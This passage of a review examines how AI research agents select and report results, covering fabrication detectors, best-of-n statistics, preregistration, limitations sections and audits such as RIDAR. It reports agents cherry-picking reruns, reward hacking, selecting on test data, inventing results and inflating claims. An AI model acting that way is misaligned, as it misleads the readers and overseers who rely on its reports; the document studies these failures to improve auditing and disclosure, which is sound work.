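An automatic fabrication detector can be wrong, and a false accusation may prevent an honest researcher from publishing a paper. Woo and colleagues measured how often such detectors are wrong. They compared their own research agent, YouRA, with two others on ten machine-learning tasks, and four judge models flagged suspected fabrications in the agents' papers. Three people then checked 270 of the flags, 90 for each agent.

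| Accusation | Flags checked | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented methodology | 102 | 92 | 90.2% |
| Faked experimental results | 85 | 64 | 75.3% |
| Mathematical errors | 21 | 15 | 71.4% |
| Nonexistent citations | 62 | 32 | 51.6% |
| All | 270 | 203 | 75.2% |

About a quarter of the judges' flags for faked results were wrong, as were nearly half of their flags for citations. The share of confirmed flags was similar for the three agents, so the errors did not distort the comparison between them much, but they did inflate the totals. For example, the judges raised 420 flags against YouRA's papers, of which Woo and colleagues estimate that 317 were genuine problems.

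The human checks could also be wrong. A fourth person reviewed 90 of the flags and agreed with the original verdict on 69. This person was stricter in 18 of the 21 disagreements, so the judges may have been right somewhat more often than the table suggests. The audit covered only passages that the judges had flagged, so it does not measure how many inventions they missed.

In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found similar reliability in a related task. Their automatic judge scored attempts to reproduce published claims from 1 to 5. On 40 attempts that experts had scored independently, it came within one point of the expert 80% of the time. They use its failure-type labels only to describe patterns across many attempts, not as established findings about any single attempt.

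Fabrication flags call for the same caution. A rate of confirmed flags can help compare agents, but a charge against one report needs its own evidence. The accuser should quote the claim, list the files searched and show the closest entry found, so that the people responsible for the report can point to any source the search missed.

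## Reporting the runs that were not chosen

An agent can link every number in its report to the right file and still mislead readers. If it ran an experiment 20 times and reports only the best result, the number is real and its provenance annotation is correct, but readers will take it for a typical result.

A selection policy is the rule that determines which of the attempted runs go into the report. Every report follows one, even if nobody wrote it down. To disclose it, a report has to state:

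- how many attempts there were
- what varied between them, such as the random seed, the method or the analysis
- who or what chose among them
- which data the choice relied on

### What counts as an attempt

An attempt is any run that produced a value for the reported quantity, or would have if nobody had stopped it. Rerunning an unchanged script with a new random seed counts, and so does a new analysis of old data, because each gives the agent another chance at a favourable number. A training run that the agent stops early because the first scores look poor is also an attempt. A program that crashes before it produces anything gives the agent no result to choose, so a report can count crashes separately. It should still explain them, since a simulation may crash under the same conditions where the method fails.

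People also select among whole runs, for example by starting ten agents and publishing only the best of their papers. The agents cannot disclose this if they don't know about each other, so the person has to. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* points out that selection can also happen at publication, when a developer submits many generated papers to conferences, announces the acceptances and never mentions the rest.

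### The best of n runs

Suppose that n runs differ only by chance and their results follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected value of the best run is μ + m_n σ, where

m_n = ∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx.

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The integrand describes one run landing at x while the other n − 1 fall below it, with a factor of n because any run can be the best.

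An agent might test a new training method that has no real effect, using a benchmark on which the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

| Runs | m_n | Expected lead of the best run over the mean | Chance that at least one run leads by 0.82 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 points | 10% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 points | 23% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 points | 40% |
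| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 points | 64% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 points | 99% |

The best of 20 runs scores about 0.9 points above their mean. If the agent compares that run with the average of many baseline runs, it will report a gain of about 0.9 points for a method that has no effect.

A reader who knows the number of runs and their spread can correct for this. If the method has no real effect, the best of 20 runs will still lead by 0.9 points or more about half the time, so such a gain is no evidence for the method. A lead of 1.5 points or more would occur by chance only 2.7% of the time. To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5%, the reader should require a lead of about 1.4 points, compared with 0.82 for a single run. Agents rarely make this correction themselves. Ding and colleagues observe that agents now calculate p-values automatically, but their pipelines have no step that checks whether a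 test suits the data or needs correcting for the number of tests.

The correction also depends on what varied between runs. If the 20 runs tried 20 different methods, some methods may really be better than others. If the methods' true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the winner is expected to lead the average by m_n √(τ² + σ²), and a fraction τ² / (τ² + σ²) of this lead is real. For example, if τ and σ are both 0.5 points, the winner appears to be 1.3 points better than average, and half of that lead is luck.

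Running the winner again separates the two parts. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) gives agents simulated laboratory campaigns of 60 noisy measurements and calls the gap between the candidate an agent nominates and the best candidate it measured selection loss. Repeated measurements reduce this loss by averaging out the noise. In a report, new runs that were not used to choose the winner give an unbiased estimate of its performance. Four such runs would reduce the standard error in the example to 0.25 points.

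Picking the best run is legitimate if people will use what that run produced. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, finds that a few attempts are enough to select a good artifact, provided someone has checked that it obeys the rules, but that ranking the agents takes tens of runs. A laboratory may therefore train 20 models, choose one on validation data and report its score on untouched test data. If that model scores 71.4, the laboratory may report 71.4 as the model's score, but it would need the average over all 20 runs to report a score for its method.

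Agents also select results during a run by building on whatever seems to work. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) rescored the logs of earlier agent runs, including eight attempts to speed up the training of a small language model. In those eight runs, only 16% of the results that agents read as improvements beat the run's best result so far, yet later experiments built on 91% of these supposed improvements. On a set of chip-design tasks, 29% of the supposed improvements were real. Agents there built on 52% of the supposed improvements and 60% of the results they had read as no improvement, so false improvements did not influence later work in the same way. In either case, a report that describes only the final method does not show how many lucky results led to it.

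### Four pitfalls in two systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four kinds of faulty choice in two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. The agents' task was to predict whether a string of coloured shapes satisfies a hidden rule, which the researchers invented so that it could not have been in the models' training data. They measured how well an AI auditor could detect each kind of faulty choice from the agent's paper alone, and from the paper with its logs and code.

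| Pitfall | Test | What the agents did | Auditor's accuracy, paper alone | With logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | Choose 4 of 20 datasets whose names conceal their difficulty | Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of runs. The AI Scientist favoured easy datasets when it could see earlier best scores | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | Wrong labels limit the accuracy an honest method can expect to 80% or 70% | Neither trained on test data, but some runs used a subset or a self-made dataset, and the papers did not always disclose it | 45.5% | 80.0% |
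| Metric misuse | Choose between two equally valid metrics when noise has lowered one of them | Neither favoured the flattering metric, but the order in the instructions affected the choice | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection bias | Reverse the test scores of candidate experiments and leave the other scores alone | Both chose candidates with high test scores more often | 53.5% | 70.0% |

Luo and colleagues tested for post-hoc selection using five experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked so that the one with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score. They then gave the top candidate the worst test score and the bottom candidate the best. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen as before. The AI Scientist picked the top candidate in 82% of trials before the change and 31.5% after it, while its selection of the bottom candidate rose from 0% to 49%.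 Agent Laboratory shifted less, from 78.5% to 43.5% for the top candidate and from 1% to 10% for the bottom one.

Once test scores have influenced the choice of model, the winner's test score is no longer a fair estimate of its performance. This is true even if the scores were used for a defensible reason, such as that a model that does well in validation and badly on the test set may have a real fault. The experiment shows that both systems select on test data, but not how much this inflated the scores in their papers.

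Overall, the auditor's accuracy rose from 51%, which is no better than guessing, to 74%. For post-hoc selection, the auditor found 32% of the cases from the paper alone and 67% with the full records, while the false alarm rate barely changed (25% and 27%). This supports releasing the logs, but the conditions favoured the auditor. The auditor was a language model with written rules for the pitfall it was looking for. Half of the cases contained the pitfall, and Luo and colleagues had inserted some of the pitfalls by hand, altering code and logs to match.

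Real audits would be harder. If 10 papers in 100 had selected on test data, the same auditor would catch about 7 of them and wrongly accuse about 24 of the other 90. A stated selection policy gives an auditor a specific claim to compare with the logs.

### Agents that knew, and agents that didn't cherry-pick

In the systems Luo and colleagues tested, a built-in scoring step chose the runs, so no model had to decide to mislead anyone. Newer agents sometimes select runs knowingly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, describes InnovationEval, a test in which agents must invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training. The agents' methods had to beat a strong baseline, and the evaluators compared them with a technique from a recent human paper that the models had not seen. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours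 of GPU time.

Both agents struggled and began repeating nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved states of the model during training). It mentioned the reruns in its write-up only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol left its own out entirely. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% in a comparison at similar running times that excluded the gains the evaluators ruled out. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

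Owen and Bye call this likely reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, but they leave open how far it was intentional. Either way, the missing disclosure misleads readers. An honest report would have described the weak result as the "best of 12 near-identical runs".

The CRUX project's case studies, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came out differently. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors then reviewed the results. Before the experiments, seven of the 11 collaborators the team surveyed expected the agent to p-hack (try analyses until one looks significant) or cherry-pick results, and four expected it to misreport or lie about an experiment's success.

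The team then read the raw model calls and all the committed code, and found no significant reward hacking. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Five times, subagents (helpers to which the main agent delegated work) invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five cases before the final draft.

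The agents reported their choices honestly but chose poorly. They tried their most ambitious ideas first and rejected them after small, weak experiments. David Africa, who reviewed one of the papers, thought the results were clearly the product of post hoc choices. Some collaborators argued that settling early on a negative result resembles reward hacking, though the study's definition excludes it. An agent can therefore be very selective without hiding anything. To judge whether a negative result means much, a reader needs a list of the dropped hypotheses and the size of the test that eliminated each one.

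The two evaluations differed even when the model was the same. When the CRUX team repeated one study with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding, whereas in InnovationEval Sol left out its reruns. The tasks may explain the difference, since InnovationEval rewarded a higher score, which a lucky run can produce, while the CRUX agents had to satisfy a reviewer. With so few runs in either evaluation, this is only a plausible guess, but it suggests that reports on tasks that reward a high score need the closest check for undisclosed attempts.

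### Sixteen sessions, one database

A reader of a single report can't tell which of its findings another run would repeat. Kim (2026), in *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, gave the same task to 16 separate sessions of Claude Opus 5. Each session had up to a week to search a database of 12,499 metal-organic frameworks (porous crystals of metal atoms and organic molecules) for the one that stores the most usable methane.

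The number of structures that sessions reported screening ranged from 106 to 5,006, and four reports gave no total. Eight agents also designed new structures, 2,253 in all. Despite these differences, 11 agents reported the same copper framework, with a capacity near 200 cubic centimetres of methane per cubic centimetre of material. Kim's independent calculations gave it the highest value among the valid structures measured. Agents that screened more structures did not find noticeably more of the ten best ones. The other sessions' reports would have strengthened a reader's confidence in this framework.

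They would also have strengthened confidence in a mistake. Fifteen of the 16 agents named another copper entry as the best material, with capacities between 206.7 and 207.2. Whoever prepared the database had removed negatively charged ions from this structure along with the solvent, and the resulting gap looked like storage space. The other agent avoided the error only because it never examined the entry.

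The best-of-n formula does not account for this error. The 15 reported values had a standard deviation of 0.12, so publishing the highest would have added only about 0.2 to the average, whereas the missing ions lifted the entry about 7 above the best valid material. Repeated runs reveal errors that vary from run to run, but not errors that all the runs share. A selection policy should therefore state which of the model, database, software and instructions stayed the same and which varied.

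Eight of the agents had to pass enforced checks, including a fresh run of their main result. All eight reproduced their headline numbers, compared with one of the eight unchecked agents. But seven of the checked agents still named the defective entry, having reproduced a correct calculation on the wrong structure.

### Preregistration and flow diagrams

Human researchers have two established ways to make selection visible. In preregistration, they make a dated record of their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before they see the data, so readers can distinguish a planned test from one they thought of afterwards. A participant flow diagram, which the CONSORT guideline requires for reports of randomised trials, shows how many people the researchers assessed, assigned to each treatment, lost during the trial and included in the analysis, with reasons for the losses.

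Kim used preregistration for the study of the 16 sessions. Before launch, Kim published a cryptographic fingerprint of the instructions, group assignments, budgets, scoring rules and analysis plan, which makes later changes detectable. Kim also logged amendments, so a reader can reconstruct the flow of agents much like the flow of patients in a trial:

| Stage | Agents |
|---|---|
| Planned for the main study | 20 |
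| Deferred when Kim cut the budget before launch | 4 |
| Launched and analysed | 16, with 8 in each group |
| Stopped at the spending limit | 12 of the 16 |
| Ended by filing a final report | 4 of the 16 |
| Pilot agents, excluded under the plan | 2 |

The plan allowed the four deferred agents to run only if the main comparison gave a p-value between 0.05 and 0.25. The p-value was 1.0, so they never ran. Without this rule, a reader might wonder whether Kim had stopped at 16 agents because the results looked good. Two workspaces accidentally received files from another session. Kim kept them in the analysis, where 15 of 16 agents named the defective entry, and also reported the result without them, which was 13 of 14.

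Flow diagrams are easy to adapt to research agents, because the surrounding program can count every run that starts, fails or finishes. Preregistration is harder to adapt, because a clinical trial takes months, while an agent can run a quick experiment, see the outcome and write a "plan" a few minutes later. The plan is useful as evidence only if the surrounding program dates it and withholds the evaluation data until the agent has stored the plan. Someone can also start 20 agents, let each register its own plan and publish the one that succeeds. Registration has to cover the level at which the selection happens, so in this case the person must register the 20 runs.

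*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that a plan should fix, including the model version, sampling settings, random seeds, the rule for excluding runs, the method for combining results, and the metric. The list is for studies in which AI agents are the subjects, but a research agent that tests another model makes the same choices. DREAMS applies part of this idea when its supervisor names in advance the results that the report must contain.

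A fixed plan works better for testing a known hypothesis than for an open search, where much of an agent's value comes from following up surprises. In an open search, the agent can explore freely while keeping count of its attempts, then register the candidate it selects and a plan to test it on fresh data. The report labels the search exploratory and bases its main claim on the test.

### Asking agents to refute their own claims

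Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, worry about experiments that nobody ran because they might have disproved the claim. A list of attempts doesn't reveal these. To show how easily agents produce support for a chosen conclusion, they gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one agent to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no connection. Each agent reached its assigned conclusion using defensible methods, as instructed.

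The results conflict less than they appear to, partly because the agents used different units. The first agent found a change of −0.045 points on a depression questionnaire (95% interval −0.068 to −0.023) per 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre. The second agent's estimate, converted to the same unit, was +0.005 (−0.050 to +0.060). This interval contains the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis could not rule out that effect. The agents still reached opposite headline conclusions, and a reader who saw only one report would not know that the instructions had specified the answer. The selection policy should therefore include the agent's instructions.

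Fa and Culjak propose a falsification-first standard for claims based on analysing existing data. Each claim would come with the best attempt to refute it, such as a check for a confounding factor or for dependence on an arbitrary choice. Publishers would require a runnable analysis, and reviewers would use agents to attack it. Readers should treat a claim as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

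Fa and Culjak's main argument is that if an agent can produce an analysis with almost no time or money, it can attempt a refutation just as easily. Scientists have always known that they should try to break their own results, but preferred to spend the time on the next paper. The argument is convincing for reanalyses of existing data. It is much weaker where a test needs new measurements or thousands of GPU hours, and Fa and Culjak concede that reanalysis cannot replace experiments.

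Attempts to refute a claim can also be reported selectively. An agent could run 20 checks and report only the three that its claim survived, so the report has to give the total number of checks. POPPER, a system that Fa and Culjak cite, reduces the problem by designing a sequence of tests and combining their results to control the false positive rate.

A harder problem is that an agent may not recognise a refutation. At least ten of Kim's 16 agents noted that their best material looked odd, for example because of its bare copper atoms, and treated the oddity as the reason for its high capacity. One built a chemical check and correctly calculated a charge of +8 on the copper atoms, which should have exposed the missing ions, but it then balanced the charge with negative groups that weren't in the file. A reviewer from another model family has a better chance of noticing such an error, as happened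 with Fujimura's wetland study, though it may share the same assumptions. Falsification-first reporting is worth requiring for a report's main claims, provided the attempts at refutation go into the selection record and someone other than the original agent makes at least some of them.

### Disclosure without burying the reader

All this detail could make reports unreadable. Agents already tend to write too much. Among the CRUX reviewers, Africa called one paper "dense and heavily hedged", and Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other, could not quickly tell what was important. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of running better experiments. A long list of failed runs could also make the main point hard to find, and an agent could even use it to hide an important failure among trivial ones.

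The objection is a good reason to keep the full list out of the main text, but the reviewers were complaining about hedging and engineering detail. A selection policy can be described briefly: "We trained the model 20 times, changing only the random seed. The agent chose the run with the highest validation score. That run scored 71.4 on the test set, which the agent had not used before. The mean of all 20 was 70.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5." Readers can compare 71.4 with 70.5 to see how much the choice contributed.

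A search over hundreds of variants also needs a table, with one row for each kind of change showing the number of attempts and the range of results. Each row can link to a machine-readable file of the individual runs. A failure that contradicts the main claim belongs next to that claim, however many other runs the report moves to an appendix. An example is a method that worked on three datasets and failed on a fourth.

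## What a limitations section must say

The limitations section must explain where an agent's conclusions stop applying, because a full list of attempts shows only what the agent tried. A limitation is a specific condition under which a claim would fail or would not extend to other cases. Suppose a report claims that one translation program makes fewer errors than another. The claim fails if the better-scoring program saw the test sentences during training, and it does not extend to Finnish if the agent tested only French and German.

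Researchers usually define a limitation loosely. Ross and Bibler Zaidi (2019), in *Limited by our limitations*, mean any weakness in a study that may influence its outcomes and conclusions. Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022), in *REAL ML*, use a similar definition for machine learning, but one theorist they interviewed defined a limitation more strictly, as an assumption without which the result no longer holds. The stricter definition has a practical advantage because a writer who follows it has to name both a claim and the condition it depends on.

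### Disclaimers, apologies and plans

Several other kinds of sentence often appear under the heading "Limitations". These examples are invented:

| Sentence | Kind | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Readers should interpret our results with caution." | Disclaimer | Nothing, because it names no claim and no condition |
| "Unfortunately, we lacked the time for more experiments." | Apology | Why something is missing, but not which claim it affects |
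| "Future work will test larger models." | Plan | That a gap may exist, if the reader works it out |
| "We tested models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the speed-up may not hold for larger ones." | Limitation | Which claim is at risk, and when |

Smith and colleagues describe three styles of writing about limitations, taken from Lingard and Watling. In the confessional, authors beg reviewers to forgive their flaws. In the dismissal, they mention a weakness only to play it down. In the reflection, they consider how their assumptions affect the findings. Smith and colleagues prefer the reflection but find the other two common.

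Plans for future work are the easiest to mistake for limitations. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the limitations sections of 16,067 papers from ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language technology. The model found no limitations in the sections of 90 of the 2025 papers (1.4%). Some of these authors left going beyond two cases to future work without admitting that they had studied only two. *LimGen* (2024), which includes a manual reading of 60 papers, reports the same habit.

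A plan for future work does no harm when it follows a stated limitation, as it often does. Thaeprasit and colleagues found that future work made up 40.2% of the non-limitation passages directly after a limitation, compared with 32.8% when they shuffled the passages within each section. Statements of strong results made up 17.5% of the passages directly before a limitation, compared with 11.8% after shuffling. Authors may be softening bad news, but the order of passages cannot establish their intent.

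### A test for each sentence

If a sentence would be just as true in an unrelated report, it is not a limitation. Ross and Bibler Zaidi complain about stock phrases such as "small sample size" and "single institution study", which fail this test, as does "language models can make mistakes" in an agent's report.

An important warning that applies to a whole class of studies can still pass the test if it is made specific to the study. For example, an observational study cannot by itself establish a cause, and Ross and Bibler Zaidi note that authors often forget to say so. This warning passes once it names the likely alternative explanation, as in "people who took the supplement also exercised more, which could explain their better health".

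A sentence can also pass the test and still be trivial. *All That Glitters Isn't Gold* (ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues, 2013) contrasts two departures from a study plan. In one, 29 of 1,000 blood samples waited 2% longer than planned before refrigeration. In the other, a trial drug contained only 10% of the intended active compound. Both are specific, but only the second clearly threatens the conclusion. The writer therefore also has to say which claim would change, and how.

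Ross and Bibler Zaidi recommend describing the limitation, its implications, the alternative approaches, and the steps taken to reduce the problem. Puhan, Akl and colleagues (2012), in *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies*, also want the direction and size of any bias. They give the example of a questionnaire that correctly identifies 80% of people exposed to a risk and 90% of those not exposed. Suppose that half of the people were exposed, and that exposure doubles the risk of a disease from 10% to 20%. The group labelled "exposed" would then have a risk of 18.9% and the other group 11.8%, so exposure would appear to multiply the risk by 1.6 rather than 2. Readers who know the error rates can work out that the true effect is probably larger than the reported one, which they could not tell from the statement "exposure data may be inaccurate" alone.

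### Two vague sentences rewritten

*RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the records of agent runs for breaches of research integrity. Two agent reports discussed in the paper show what a useful statement of limitations would have looked like.

In the first case, an agent developed SPCD, a method that lets a language model generate several tokens at once while reusing stored intermediate results (its cache). SPCD processed about half as many positions per token as a baseline called MR. The agent had no measurement for a second rival method and had noted that it could not assign a comparable figure to a third. It still concluded that SPCD was the most cache-efficient method of its kind. A vague limitation would be:

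"Our comparison with existing methods was not exhaustive."

A useful one would be:

"We compared SPCD's cache use only with MR's, on two benchmarks. We did not measure n-gram speculation and have no comparable figure for Fast-dLLM/Dream, so either may be more efficient than SPCD."

In the second case, an agent combined several image models to recognise plant diseases. To see whether its choice of models was stable, it repeated the selection on 40 random resamples of the predictions. It then added another model without repeating the check, but reported that the check had validated the final combination. Here the vague version would be:

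"The choice of models may depend on the data."

The useful version would be:

"We checked the selection before adding ConvNeXtV2 and did not repeat the check. Swin-L appeared in 38 of 40 resamples, CaFormer in 25 and EVA02 in 22, so only Swin-L was a stable choice."

Both rewritten sentences contradict the agents' conclusions, so adding them to a separate section would not be enough. The agents would also have to withdraw the claims "most cache-efficient" and "validated".

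### The kinds an agent's report needs

Many researchers Smith and colleagues interviewed at first thought of limitations only as a lack of generality or robustness. An agent's report needs to cover a wider range of limitations. The example sentences below are invented, though three draw on cases from earlier sections.

| Kind | What the report has to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the data | Which cases the data cover, and which claims go beyond them | "All recordings are of adults, so the error rate may not hold for children." |
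| Weakness of the method | The method's known error, with its direction and size | "PBE overestimates silicon's lattice constant by about 0.9%, so our values for similar crystals are probably too large." |
| Steps planned but not completed | The planned step, how far the agent got, and which claim relied on it | "We planned two settings for each family of functions but ran one, so the ranking may differ at the other." |
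| Checks not made | The missing check and the error it could have caught | "We did not check the best structure for missing ions, which would make its capacity look too high." |
| Conditions of the run | Model version, variation between whole runs, and information lost on the way | "We ran the agent once. After its context was compacted, it could not recover why it had excluded two datasets, so the average may be biased." |

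A limitations section should cover the conditions of the agent's run, which have no close counterpart in most human papers. Giving the model's name and version only describes the study, so the report should also explain which claims these details affect. If an agent chose its own analysis and ran only once, the report should disclose this next to any conclusion that depends on that choice. It should also disclose lost context next to the conclusions it affects, if that context included a reason, a warning or an exclusion.

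Researchers disagree about how much a limitations section should say about what is unknown. One participant in the study by Smith and colleagues wanted authors to make every "I don't know" explicit. Another objected that speculative warnings can discourage useful work, and compared them to health warnings that persist for decades without evidence. An agent can avoid speculative warnings by stating what it didn't test, such as "not tested on children", and predicting a failure only if it has a reason to expect one.

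An agent given this table as a form to fill in could produce five stock sentences. When Smith and colleagues first showed people a list of limitation types, the people fixated on the examples. Asking first about the study's decisions, constraints and failed steps led to more open thinking. A language model would plausibly copy the examples too, so it is better to have the agent go through its decisions first and then use the table to look for gaps.

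### How human authors do

Ioannidis (2007) searched 400 papers from highly cited journals for the words "limitation", "caveat" and "caution", and found at least one of them in 17%. According to The Embassy of Good Science's *Limitations are not properly acknowledged in the scientific literature*, only 1% used the word "limitation" in the abstract, and none discussed a limitation that affected the conclusions. Ter Riet and colleagues point out that a word search misses limitations phrased in other ways, and had pairs of reviewers read 300 biomedical papers instead. In *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations* (2019), Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet used software to compare 446 reports of randomised trials before and after peer review.

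| Study | Papers | Share with no limitation found |
|---|---|---|
| Ioannidis | 400 papers from 2005 | 83% (word search) |
| ter Riet and colleagues | 300 papers from 2007 | 27% |
| Keserlioglu and colleagues | 446 trial reports from 2015 | 45% as submitted, 33% as published |

In the sample of ter Riet and colleagues, the papers that stated limitations had a median of three. But in 84% of these papers, the authors did not temper their conclusions to match. This is a more serious failure than a missing section, because many readers see only the abstract, and only 5% of all the papers mentioned a limitation there. Puhan and colleagues suggest ending the results part of every abstract with a sentence on the one or two main limitations. An agent's report could easily follow this rule, and a program could check for the sentence.

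A conference rule can make authors write a limitations section. EMNLP has required one since 2022 and ACL since 2023. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for these conferences, rejects papers without the section before review. The section does not count towards the page limit. Thaeprasit and colleagues found such a section in fewer than 10% of papers before the rule, in 97.8% at EMNLP 2022 and in all papers at EMNLP 2025.

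The rule's effect on content is less clear. The median section length stayed at about 140 to 150 words after the rule, while the average number of different limitation types rose to about three. Limits of scope, such as testing only small models, appeared in about 30% of sections in 2020 and over 65% in 2025. Mentions of methodological constraints became less common. Large language models spread through the field in the same years, so Thaeprasit and colleagues do not attribute these shifts to the rule.

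In a comparison of 29 research areas and 40 types of limitation, only 32 of the 1,160 combinations differed significantly from the field average. This is only weak evidence that many authors write interchangeable limitations sections, because many combinations are too rare for a difference to show up, and a broad type such as "scope limitation" can include very specific sentences.

The AACL 2025 Student Research Workshop's *Author Guidelines* forbid new methods, analyses or results in the limitations section, so an author cannot report an awkward result only there. Agents' reports could adopt the same rule.

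### Do authors pay for candour?

More than half of the participants in the study by Smith and colleagues raised the concern that admitting limitations makes rejection more likely. One tried to disclose only a few, to avoid giving reviewers "fuel". Puhan and colleagues suspect that biomedical authors believe being open about limitations beyond a certain point lowers their chances of acceptance, perhaps to zero.

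Conferences have tried to remove authors' fear that disclosing limitations will count against them. ACL Rolling Review tells authors that it will instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty, and that a limitation may do more damage if a reviewer discovers it than if the authors disclose it. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS told its reviewers in 2025 that authors should generally gain from being open about limitations, and repeated this for its datasets track in 2026.

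The fear of being penalized for reporting limitations is well documented, but there is little evidence of an actual penalty. Ross and Bibler Zaidi cite a study of medical education journals in which reviewers often gave the handling of limitations as a reason for acceptance, though a well-handled limitation may simply be a sign of a good paper. Experiments in *No harm in being self-corrective* found that members of the public did not trust researchers less for being self-critical about their earlier findings, but did trust them less for presenting findings as fixed and definite. However, the public does not decide which papers are published. Keserlioglu and colleagues propose comparing rejected with accepted manuscripts, which would test for a penalty more directly.

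Agents can face the same incentive if a reviewer's score guides their revisions. One AI reviewer gave drafts higher scores for invented experiments, so developers who use such scores should check that honestly reporting a limitation does not lower them.

### Overexcited agents

An agent that mistakes a broken experiment for a success has no reason to list the breakage as a limitation. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* calls this failure overexcitement. Its agents, built on models from 2025, treated meaningless outputs, such as a prediction error of exactly zero, as confirmation of a hypothesis. They wrote drafts claiming a "first ever comprehensive assessment" even though the results were statistically invalid. In one project, the agent tested its hypothesis even though the baseline performed 95% below published benchmarks, which made any comparison with it meaningless.

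The people running the project had to tone down the claims. They suspect that the models' training rewarded agreeable and helpful answers more than scientific doubt. They observed only four projects and did not count the failures, so their work shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

Siow and colleagues ran six combinations of model and agent software on 50 research tasks each and used RIDAR to count violations in the 300 trajectories. In RIDAR, one model reads a trajectory segment by segment, proposes violations and cites the lines that support them. A model from another developer then accepts or rejects each proposal and looks for omissions. RIDAR found 3,964 violations, an average of 13.2 per run, and only one run had none.

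Two of RIDAR's 14 categories account for 57.6% of the violations. The larger is misreporting (1,541 cases), in which the agent did the work but described it in a way that doesn't match the records. The other is inflation (741 cases), in which the agent overstates the scope or certainty of a result or its own contribution, or conceals a limitation that matters to the conclusion.

To test RIDAR, 17 experienced AI researchers marked violations in 60 other trajectories. RIDAR found 83.3% of the violations they marked, and 87.1% of its findings matched one of them, which gives an F1 score of 85.2%. If the same rates held for the 300 runs, false alarms and misses would nearly cancel out, and the true total would be about 4,100. The F1 score falls to 72.5% when a match also requires the same category, so the figure of 57.6% is less certain than the total.

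The finding that 299 of 300 runs had a violation is less serious than it sounds, because a single overstatement among the many claims in a long report counts as a violation. The tasks also deliberately included opportunities to cheat, such as test answers in a folder that the agents could open. These probably raised the number of runs that exploited test data, but they do not explain why agents misdescribed their own work. The models included Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 but not the strongest available, and the tasks covered only mathematics and machine learning.

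### Overstated certainty and lost doubts

RIDAR has a fixed set of questions about each claim, and two of them bear directly on limitations. The first is whether the records support words of certainty and completeness, such as "all", "verified", "exhaustive" or "significant". For example, an agent that tried 10,000 arrangements of circles may report the best one it found but may not call it the best possible, because a finite search cannot rule out a better one. Fixing the claim often means changing one word, but the auditor has to compare that word with what the agent ran.

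The second question is whether the agent included its doubts, admissions and intentions in the report. To answer it, the auditor looks for doubts the agent expressed in the trajectory and checks whether they appear in the report. The SPCD agent fails on both questions. It deleted a figure after recognising that the figure was not a measurement, but it left its doubts about the comparison out of the conclusion.

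The doubts an agent wrote down while working are the easiest limitations for it to report, because it has already put them into words. Agents settle most of the doubts they raise, so the report needs only those that were still open when the agent stopped. If the agent settled an important doubt about a main claim, it helps to name the check that settled it.

### Correcting the agent before it finishes

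Siow and colleagues also tested whether agents would correct their reports. A single auditing model followed each run and sent its findings to the agent. When the agent tried to finish, the surrounding program kept the session open until the auditor had read the rest of the trajectory. The agent then received the remaining findings and could revise its files, within limits on time and rounds.

They reran 20 tasks with three combinations of model and software and compared the 60 new runs with the originals. The average number of violations per run at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4 (36.8%). Invented citations, misused citations and misreported work fell most, accounting for 198 of the 328 violations removed. Inflated claims were not among these top three, perhaps because replacing a wrong number is easier than deciding how much a result supports.

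In eight of the 60 pairs, the corrected run ended with more violations than the original. Siow and colleagues examined the 67 violations left in those runs. The live auditor had missed 85.1% of them, its feedback had arrived too late for 10.4%, and incomplete repairs explained the other 4.5%. Agents therefore seem willing to correct faults that someone points out, and the main difficulty is finding those faults.

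The gain may be smaller than it looks. The same model, with the same questions, was used both to give the agents feedback and to propose violations for the final count, so the agents may partly have learned to pass that model's checks. The experiment also had no control group that received only a general reminder to recheck its reports, and such a reminder might have produced some of the same gain.

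### Whether a model can report its own faults

Human authors often know more than they publish. Keserlioglu and colleagues cite a survey by Horton, who questioned the researchers who wrote ten papers in the medical journal *The Lancet*. The researchers often admitted, when asked directly, to important weaknesses that were not in the article. A model might likewise disclose more if asked separately from the report.

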